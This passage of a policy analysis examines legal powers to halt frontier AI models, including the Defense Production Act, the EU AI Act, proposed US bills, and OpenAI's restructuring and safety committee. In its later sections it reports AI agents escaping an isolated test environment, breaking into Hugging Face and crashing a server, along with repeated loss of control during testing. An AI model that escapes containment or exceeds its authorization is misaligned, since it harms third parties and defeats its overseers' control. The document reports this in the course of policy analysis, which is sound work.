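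The Act's best-known power is the priority order. The government gives a contract a rating, and the company must fill it before any unrated order. Officials used priority orders during the COVID-19 pandemic to get masks and ventilators made sooner. The Act also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence, which on its face is a much broader power. When LawAI wrote, no administration had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War.

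The government could use a priority order to stop a training run in a rented data centre indirectly, by ordering so much computing time from the centre's owner that the developer had to wait. The government would need a defence purpose for that computing time and money to pay for it, and the developer might find chips elsewhere. It could also use the allocation power to reserve chips for companies that met its safety requirements, or order other companies to put different work ahead of frontier models. LawAI considers both possible in theory but calls such an approach unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely.

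A developer would object in court that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to increase production, not to prevent it. Critics made this argument against a reporting requirement, and LawAI found it doubtful in that case, but it would be stronger against an order to stop work. The Act's language about allocation might be broad enough to support such an order, but an official who needed to end a training run within a week would be relying on a power that nobody had used for decades.

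Compelling a company to supply something is closer to the Act's usual purpose, but Hegseth wanted Anthropic to remove conditions from its product, not just fill the Pentagon's orders first. Anthropic could have deleted its two contractual limits without changing the model, but changing what Claude refuses to do would have required training a different model. It is unclear whether a priority order can require either change.

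The Act may be more useful for finding out what companies are doing. Section 705 lets the government demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI apparently relied on it to make developers report how they trained powerful models, how they protected model weights and how the models performed in safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in 2025, but a later president could issue a similar one without new legislation. Such reports would cover training before a model is released, which few other American legal powers do.

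Section 708 offers companies protection from antitrust suits over voluntary agreements that the president approves. LawAI suggests that developers could use it to agree on a pause, or on how fast to increase the size of training runs. The government could not impose such an agreement, but it could remove the risk of antitrust suits as a reason for companies to refuse.

### Pressure to remove safeguards

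Anyone who wants governments to have strong powers over AI developers has to consider what officials will want from those developers, and in February 2026 officials wanted fewer restrictions. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials warned the D.C. Circuit that no company can promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to exclusion.

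The two limits concerned how the military used Claude, and keeping them would not have slowed AI research. But the majority's reasoning might also apply to a company that does slow down. The newer law covers actions that "deny" the use of a product, and the majority took "deny" to mean simply declining to grant or allow something. If a developer withdrew a model from military systems because it was worried about the model's behaviour, officials could argue that the law covers the withdrawal. The government could also use priority orders to take chips from a developer it considers reckless, or to send more chips to one it wants to win a race.

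### Other powers already on the books

LawAI ranked existing legal powers by how useful and realistic they were for overseeing frontier AI. It placed the Defense Production Act above export controls, followed by the sanctions law IEEPA, conditions on federal funding, and the consumer protection powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It expected new uses of export controls soon, as happened with the June order. Its list includes neither of the supply chain laws, which suggests that officials in a hurry may choose a tool that specialists have not considered.

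The powers lower on the list were mostly written to address other problems. They include a 1934 law on emergency control of communications, reviews of foreign investment, the Atomic Energy Act, copyright and antitrust law, and the rules on biological and chemical weapons. An official might stretch one of them to cover a particular model, but would probably face a long legal fight.

Funding conditions and consumer protection are more realistic, but neither seems able to stop a training run. A condition on funding only works on a company that needs the money, and the Pentagon's experience with Anthropic suggests that leading developers can do without it. The FTC can pursue a company that deceives its customers, for instance about a product's safety, but a developer can build a dangerous system for its own use without deceiving customers.

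LawAI concluded that the government could not build a complete oversight system from existing powers. Licensing the chips, the training and the release of frontier models would almost certainly need substantial new legislation, which LawAI thought could be years away.

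## Powers to stop a model in European law and in American bills

LawAI thought that proper oversight of frontier AI would need new American legislation, which could be years away. The European Union already has such a law, the AI Act. Under it, the European Commission can tell a developer to take a model off the European market, and since 2 August 2026 it can fine a developer that ignores it. Congress has passed nothing comparable, but in the second half of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and members of both parties proposed limits on what developers may build or release. The proposals differ mostly in how much an official would have to prove before acting, and in whether anyone could stop work on an unreleased model.

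### How the Commission can withdraw a model

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, adds duties for models that pose "systemic risk". According to Springlex's annotated *Article 93 Power to request measures*, this risk includes reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if the harm can spread at scale. Because foreseeable harm is enough, the Commission does not have to wait for an accident before acting.

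The Commission's AI Office supervises these models and can start by demanding documents. If the documents are insufficient, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. A "qualified alert" from the Act's panel of scientific experts is one likely prompt for such an investigation (text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Before evaluating a model, the office must consult a board of member states' representatives (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 92*). It can then appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including source code. Draft procedural rules would also let officials inspect model weights and the infrastructure that hosts them (MLex, *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*).

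*Article 93* of the AI Act, as published by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, allows the Commission to request that a developer comply with its ordinary duties, reduce a systemic risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article attaches no such condition to a recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". On a literal reading, the Commission could demand a recall on less evidence than it needs to demand risk-reduction measures. A court would probably not accept that, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate and a recall is much harsher.

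If a developer refuses a request under Article 93, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, or €15 million if that is higher, but the article does not let the Commission switch the model off itself. The same maximum fine applies to a developer that refuses access for an evaluation (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

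The fine is large, but a fast-growing company might decide to pay it. It is based on the previous year's turnover, so a company whose revenue had since tripled would pay at most 1% of its current revenue. The fine is therefore smallest relative to current revenue during rapid growth, when officials might most want to use it.

Many cases may end before the Commission requests anything of the developer. It can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and if the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often avoid a formal finding against them by promising to change their behaviour.

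A developer can challenge any of these decisions in the EU's Court of Justice, which can also change the size of a fine (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 169*). Under the EU treaties, a challenge does not by itself suspend a decision, so a recall could take effect before the court rules, unless the judges suspend it.

Article 93 sets no deadlines, so it is hard to say how fast the Commission would move. The closest precedent Christoph gives is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened a case against X within months of the law's main duties taking effect in August 2023, and later opened cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year. The AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only four months, and its unit for models with systemic risk is small. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain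 that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission could skip the dialogue in an emergency, but it would still need staff who could judge whether a situation was an emergency.

### Why the power stops at the European market

A recall under the Act applies to models on the European market. The Act defines "making available" as supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business. Its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

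If a developer in San Francisco finished a new model and, without selling it, used ten thousand copies to design its successor, the Commission would have nothing to recall. If the Commission had already forced the developer's previous model off the European market, the developer would have lost its European customers but could still run that model in California.

The Commission has a somewhat better argument when the developer already sells the model in Europe. It can ask the developer to reduce a systemic risk, and Article 93 does not list which measures count, so an official might try to include limits on the developer's internal use of the model. This would extend a law about products on the European market to research in another country, and the court might well reject it.

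### What American law allows

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review, in which a developer can give the government up to 30 days with a new model before release. The administration completed the framework for these reviews in August. The order rules out a licensing requirement, so officials cannot use the order to stop a release. They would need another law, such as the export rules that Commerce used against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

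States have passed their own laws, including SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes all three as transparency legislation. They are meant to have developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents, so that lawmakers can see risks as they emerge. Anthropic's policy framework of the same name, published with the essay, says California and New York already require developers to publish a safety framework and a report on the capabilities and risks of each frontier model.

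A company that truthfully reports a serious danger has complied with a transparency law. Officials learn something they might otherwise have missed, but the disclosure does not itself give them authority to halt the model. Companies also strongly influence how much officials learn. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic keeps its own safety policy separate from the document it wrote to comply with SB 53. He doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for an unwilling company to game.

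### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Anthropic's June framework would let the government block or deter the deployment of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm. It would cover models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the threshold above which the EU Act presumes systemic risk, at companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. The framework lists four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. Companies that broke the rules would pay penalties tied to their global revenue, with higher penalties for repeated violations.

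Amodei modelled the power on aviation safety. A qualified third party would test each model, and the government could block or reverse its release based on the results. He thought governments might need more aggressive measures if AI systems came to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, but advised against writing those rules yet. As he described it in June, the power applied to release, so a company could have kept using a model that failed its test for internal work, including the automated research that the framework lists as a danger.

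In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would require outside evaluators to assess companies for catastrophic risk and would set standards and licensing rules for those evaluators, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that by September senators were negotiating a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Both proposals would override some state AI laws.

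In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. It was much narrower than the company's own framework. BusinessToday's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes how a halt would work. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Commerce could act only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. Commerce would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other federal agency could halt the model's development, deployment or internal use.

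The judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators. According to Hashim, the judge would also have to consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, noted that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

Commerce could not have sent its June letter under these rules. Lutnick would have had to persuade a judge that the jailbreak created an imminent danger of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage, and the public evidence suggests he would have lost. Hashim reads the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself after a capricious government targeted it. That seems fair, and wanting such protection is not unreasonable after the events of February and June.

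The same protections would also apply when the danger was real. Few people will be able to prove that a catastrophe is imminent until it is very close, and Commerce would then have to prepare a case and win it. For comparison, Judge Lin first blocked the Pentagon's measures 23 days after Hegseth signed the exclusion, which is quick for a contested case of that size. The draft's list of dangers that could justify a halt also omitted automated AI research, although Hashim credits the draft with other provisions on such research.

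Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed by a leading laboratory had yet caused harm on the scale of the draft bill's thresholds. California's laws have similar thresholds but use them in disclosure rules. A high threshold matters little when an official only receives reports about catastrophic risk, but it matters much more when the official must meet it in court before acting.

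Critics also objected to the draft's treatment of states and evaluators. The draft would have overridden SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a developer. The draft would also have let evaluators certify themselves and let companies pay them directly. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic's head of federal affairs later conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it.

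### Amodei's proposal to cover training and internal use

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated 30 November, Amodei (2026) called for a much stronger law. He still considered a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wanted companies to slow down enough to do the work safely. He proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, outside evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and limits on the overall pace of frontier development.

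Companies would have to assess a frontier model when they begin training it, when they begin using it internally and when they release it. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would test models for risks involving biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and national security. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that regulators could then block a release, training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. This would give an American agency authority that the EU Act and Anthropic's earlier proposals lack.

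Amodei would control the overall pace by having a qualified agency set capability thresholds. The agency would block a company from training or deploying a model that passed a threshold unless its safety and security had improved to match. He preferred this to a cap on computing power because it rewards companies for making models safer, but he proposed no values for the thresholds. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, thinks this would be close to a licence to train, since the agency could prevent a training run without showing that harm was imminent.

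The speed limit would bar a developer from using a substantially more capable new model to improve later frontier models for 60 to 90 days, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Unlike the powers that officials used in February and June, the wait would apply even if no official had noticed anything wrong, and it would give officials time to look at the model.

The wait limits how often new models could feed back into research. Even if training took no time, a new model could help build the next only about four times a year with a 90-day wait, or about six times with a 60-day wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, which under the same assumption would allow about 26 times a year. Even the 90-day wait might change little at today's training speeds, but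 it would matter more if AI shortened the cycle to a few weeks.

Limiting the number of rounds does not limit how much each one achieves. The developer could keep using its older models for research during the wait, then put many copies of the new one to work the day the wait ended. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, argued that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He is right that acceleration could continue, but the wait would rule out its fastest forms.

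A regulator would also have trouble spotting violations, because it would depend on the embedded evaluators to see how a company used a new model internally. The exception for safety work would be hard to police, since a tool that helps researchers find bugs in safety experiments can do the same for any other experiment. A developer could also try to stay outside the rule by making many small improvements, each too small to start a new waiting period. A workable law would have to say how much more capable than the last model a new one must be before the wait applies.

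Bullock agreed with much of the essay but did not believe that Anthropic would support a bill based on it. He noted that the company had so far backed only one federal bill, its own October draft, which did none of these things. In October, however, he had called that draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier laboratories had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Amodei now says that advocating for his five principles will be one of his top priorities. A simple test of that would be whether Anthropic endorses a bill that includes a power over training.

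### OpenAI's capability limits and a proposed ban

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

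OpenAI sees perplexity as the most promising basis for such thresholds, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so better models score lower. It is e raised to the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each word (or fragment of a word) that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 is about equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely words.

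A regulator could compare perplexity across companies fairly easily if they all used the same test text and counted words the same way. But post-training can make a model much better at research without lowering its perplexity, so a threshold based mainly on perplexity might miss the improvement that matters most here.

OpenAI's proposal also has no one to enforce it. Parekh notes that the essay mentions no government role or waiting period. The essay calls for shared standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind, but it sets no penalty for companies that ignore them.

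The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further. It would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. A practical advantage of the pause over the other proposals is that officials would not have to judge each model separately.

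The existing laws and the main company proposals compare as follows.

| | Trigger for a halt | Evidence | Reach | Speed | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | Systemic risk or breach of duties | Documents or an evaluation | Supply in the EU | No deadline; dialogue may come first | Court of Justice, after the decision |
| US order of 2 June, in force | None | Voluntary government review | No power to halt | Up to 30 days for the review | Company can decline |
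| State transparency laws, in force | None | Companies' disclosures and incident reports | No power to halt | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Anthropic's June framework | Significant risk of catastrophic harm | Third-party tests | Release | Before or after release | Safeguards against arbitrary or political use |
| Anthropic's October draft | Imminent danger of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or severe injuries | Commerce must prove its own case | Release or deployment | 72 hours for an evaluator's report, then a court case | Federal judge, before any halt |
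| Amodei's November essay | Unacceptable risk, or capability without matching safety | Official or licensed tests, embedded evaluators | Release, training and internal use | 60 to 90 days' automatic wait; other halts need a decision | Defined administrative process |
| OpenAI's November essay | Capability without sufficient safeguards | Perplexity and other evaluations | Progress to more capable models | No waiting period | No enforcer |

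### Arbitrary orders, incumbents and China

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei had thought hard about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who would control it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes his view that the regulator would be the plan's single point of failure. The government's behaviour in 2026 strongly supports this objection. According to Judge Lin, officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them. They had also shut down its models in a letter that gave no reasons.

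Amodei did propose some safeguards against misuse of this power. His June essay limited it to four risks and asked for protection against political favouritism, and in November he called for a defined process in place of arbitrary, secretive decisions. These safeguards would help, but they depend on details he has not supplied. The October draft is more definite. It requires a judge to approve every halt, which can cause considerable delay. A law could instead let an agency order a short halt on published grounds and require a judge to review it within days. Officials could still misuse such a power, but only briefly, and a developer would not have to negotiate its way out as Anthropic did in June.

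Le Pogam also argued that rules for frontier laboratories would let companies with large legal teams write the rules and shut out competitors. The White House adviser David Sacks had made a similar charge a year earlier, accusing Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought the company's leaders were sincere, but sincere people can still write rules that suit them. The thresholds in Anthropic's framework are a better reply. They would exempt a start-up until it earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on research and development, and a company of that size could also afford lawyers.

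The October draft suggests that incumbents might also benefit by helping to write a weak law that overrides stronger state laws and makes their models look officially safe. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that even under Amodei's stronger plan, case-by-case approval would let companies continue dangerously with a "stamp of approval", because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model will become. This is a good argument for testing the evaluators as well as the models, and for giving the agency the right to refuse approval when the evidence is unclear. It is also the main argument for a general pause over any case-by-case system.

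Amodei most often cites competition with China when he rejects a pause. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If a 60- to 90-day wait delayed the next American model by the same amount, it would use up between a sixth and a half of that lead. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models. But each major model would require a new wait, and the delays could add up unless Chinese developers also slowed down.

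Amodei would combine the American rules with tighter controls on China's access to chips and rented data centres. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. He also asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included every relevant country, because the Chinese threat would no longer be an objection. Amodei's only remaining reasons for continuing would then be AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely.

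### Prospects in Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections and take control in January 2027. According to *Beyond our control* in The Business Times, their victories and growing public concern about AI have made safety legislation more likely. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive bill and that some senators want a special committee on AI. The FRONTIER Act and the Sanders–Casar bill will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass them, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

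A new law would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. In October Trump dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces". He might accept a narrower bill, particularly one that overrode state laws, which his administration has tried to restrict. Many Democrats oppose weakening those laws. Each side therefore has something the other wants, but a compromise could remove state powers in return for a federal stop power that is difficult to use.

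Amodei now says a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He intends his five principles for state and foreign laws too. California or New York could therefore enact a power over training before Congress agrees on one, provided the courts upheld it.

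## OpenAI's restructuring and the attorneys general of Delaware and California

Charity law already gives the attorneys general of Delaware and California some influence over OpenAI. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Its charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

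A charity has no shareholders who can sue when its directors neglect its purpose, so a state's attorney general can act for the public instead. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, where the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, including those incorporated elsewhere.

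### How the officials obtained their conditions

The nonprofit OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money and kept control of it. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control and have a public benefit corporation run the business. Directors of this type of for-profit company balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Under the proposal, the nonprofit would have kept a minority stake and funded work in health care, education and science.

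Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review that October, when news of the plan emerged. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) told Bonta that the petitioners had serious misconceptions about the company's charitable focus. By then OpenAI had agreed, under pressure from both attorneys general, to leave the nonprofit in control.

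The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, after Jennings and Bonta said they would not object. Until then, they had considerable leverage because either could have gone to court and left investors waiting. Afterward, they had to rely mainly on the conditions they had negotiated and their general powers over charities.

### The conditions that bear on stopping

Bonta's conditions are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed. Jennings secured almost the same ones. Four could help to stop or slow something:

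- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
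- The foundation must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in its own power over the board. It must also warn Bonta before materially changing the committee's authority.

The attorneys general do not share the committee's stop power. OpenAI does not need their approval for a model, and it does not have to notify them of a new model, a training run or an accident. Their 21 days' notice would be useful if OpenAI tried to weaken the foundation before selling shares to the public, because they could ask a judge to intervene before the change took effect.

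The committee clearly has power over releases, but its power over training and internal deployment is less certain. It oversees safety in "model development and deployment", and under the memorandum it is to have a contractual right to approve the company's actions in that area, which appears to include training. But the words "up to and including" suggest that halting a release is the most severe measure available. The contract and a board resolution from September 2024 might settle the question, but OpenAI has published neither.

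The foundation's power over the board is also weaker than it sounds. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition critical of the conversion, points out that two-thirds of shareholders can also remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months. When the deal closed, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would mostly have been overseeing themselves. The foundation also has a financial reason to prefer rapid development, because it held a stake worth about $130 billion at the time and will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

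### Microsoft's stake and the expert panel

Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI after the restructuring, a stake worth about $135 billion, according to Microsoft (2025). The foundation held another 26%. Microsoft cannot appoint directors, but if votes followed those stakes, the other shareholders would need its support to remove a director whom the foundation wanted to keep. Microsoft could therefore protect a cautious director or help remove one, but neither would immediately stop a training run.

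Microsoft's contractual rights mostly concern access to OpenAI's technology and do not include a veto over OpenAI's research or releases. Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and the 2025 terms also gave it rights to models meant only for internal use. It may pursue AGI by itself or with other partners. These rights make a halt at OpenAI less complete, because the foundation's committee supervises OpenAI and its affiliates but not Microsoft.

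The 2025 agreement also created an independent expert panel to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. Earlier agreements had left the definition vague or, reportedly, tied it to systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. Confirmation by the panel would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue, but would not have prevented OpenAI from building, using or selling the system.

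Even that role has probably ended. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive and the payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) interprets this as the end of the AGI clause. Microsoft's remaining practical leverage is the computing power it rents to OpenAI, but in 2025 it gave up its right of first refusal over new computing contracts.

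### Musk's attempt to undo the restructuring

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival, sued in 2024, accusing its leaders of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. He sought $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal as chief executive. According to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*, he also asked the court to unwind the 2025 restructuring.

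The case reached trial in the spring of 2026. On 18 May an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, as CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports. Musk said he would appeal. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict is little guide to how a timely case by an attorney general would fare. Such litigation can also be slow. The trial came about two years after Musk sued, and OpenAI kept developing models throughout.

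### The safety committee in practice

OpenAI's safety committee existed before the states set their conditions. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI removed Altman from the committee in September 2024 and gave it authority to delay launches, where previously it could only make recommendations. A year later its chair, Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, that the agreements with the states largely confirmed powers the committee already had, but he would not say whether it had ever used them.

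Kolter was more forthcoming at Musk's trial, where he testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had met no pushback. At other times, its requests for more data had held up a model. This partly answers a criticism from Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. But Kolter's testimony does not establish how long the delays lasted or what would happen if managers refused a request.

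On 28 September 2026, days after pausing some training, OpenAI said it would not yet release GPT-6.1 Astra. There is no public sign that the committee was behind this decision. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, attributes the concerns to OpenAI's researchers. Neither report mentions the committee. Its proceedings are confidential, so it may have been involved privately, but the known facts fit an ordinary management decision.

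An incident in July had tested the arrangement much harder, because it involved models that OpenAI had not released. AI agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026) traces the decisions that came before:

- On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required".
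- On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and the company repaired it.
- On 7 July it resumed the tests.

OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

A power to halt releases would not have helped here, but a right to approve safety decisions during development might have, though only if someone had told the committee what was happening. It is not publicly known whether anyone did. OpenAI has since said that the committee is overseeing the company's investigation.

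The committee's main weakness is that it depends on the company for information. Its members are part-time directors, and it has no known staff of its own. Kolter can attend the company's board meetings and must receive whatever safety information its directors receive, but neither right would alert him to a warning that staff missed or never passed up to the board.

The committee can, however, refuse to approve a model until it gets satisfactory answers, and Kolter's testimony suggests that this works. The foundation can also demand help from the company's employees, and if they disagree about what the foundation needs, its board decides. The foundation has also gained some independence from the company. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, notes that Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, joined the foundation's board in September. He and Kolter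 are the only two of its 11 directors who do not also sit on the company's board.

That reply is fairly convincing for releases, because a company with a launch planned has a reason to answer questions quickly. It is much weaker for training and internal use, which can continue while the committee works out what to ask. A committee with its own technical staff and direct access to incident reports would be in a better position, and the agreement seems to let the foundation ask for both.

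### What the attorneys general could do about a breach

Bonta can take a dispute over the memorandum to the San Francisco Superior Court, whose jurisdiction OpenAI has accepted. If the company denied the committee its approval right, for instance, he could ask a judge to enforce it. His decision not to object also depended on OpenAI's information being accurate and complete, so he could try to reopen the matter if it was not. Unwinding the restructuring would be much harder now that investors have put in another $122 billion.

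Jennings in Delaware and Bonta in California could each sue the foundation's directors for neglecting their duty to the mission. According to Not For Private Gain, either could in principle intervene if the committee allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons. But judges usually defer to directors' judgment, and a committee that had studied the evidence and honestly reached the wrong conclusion would probably win.

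In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary order within days, but gathering enough information to request one takes longer. After the Hugging Face attack, Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on 1 October, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. By his account, the company had provided little more than public material and redacted messages, though it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

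In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances (conditions that endanger the public) rather than on charity law. This was probably sensible, because he can challenge the unsafe testing directly without having to prove what the foundation's directors knew or whether they put profit first. He also cites the race towards recursive self-improvement as a reason developers need adequate safeguards and oversight.

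If Bonta wins, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests and monitors models before release, which would intervene further in the company's internal work than the Commerce Department's June order did. To get an order stopping training altogether, he would have to persuade the judge that lesser measures were not enough. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, objected that the state had singled out one company over a problem every major laboratory has found. He told the Associated Press that the company had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

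California also has a financial interest in OpenAI's growth. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), AI companies in the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. In its agreement with Bonta, OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters in California. Bonta still sued, but a long halt to training would cost the state much more than stronger safeguards on testing would.

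## Anthropic's public listing and what its investors can stop

Anthropic has no charitable parent like OpenAI's, so it never went through a restructuring on which Bonta and Jennings could impose conditions. But it has had public shareholders since 19 November 2026. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each before trading began on the Nasdaq exchange that day. The listing may have given some power over the company to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales, and to the investors themselves.

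### What the SEC can refuse

The Securities Act of 1933 forbids a company to sell shares to the public until its registration statement, usually filed on Form S-1, takes effect. In the statement, the company describes its business, accounts and risks. The SEC therefore seems to have a default veto over the sale, a kind of power that few outsiders hold over AI developers.

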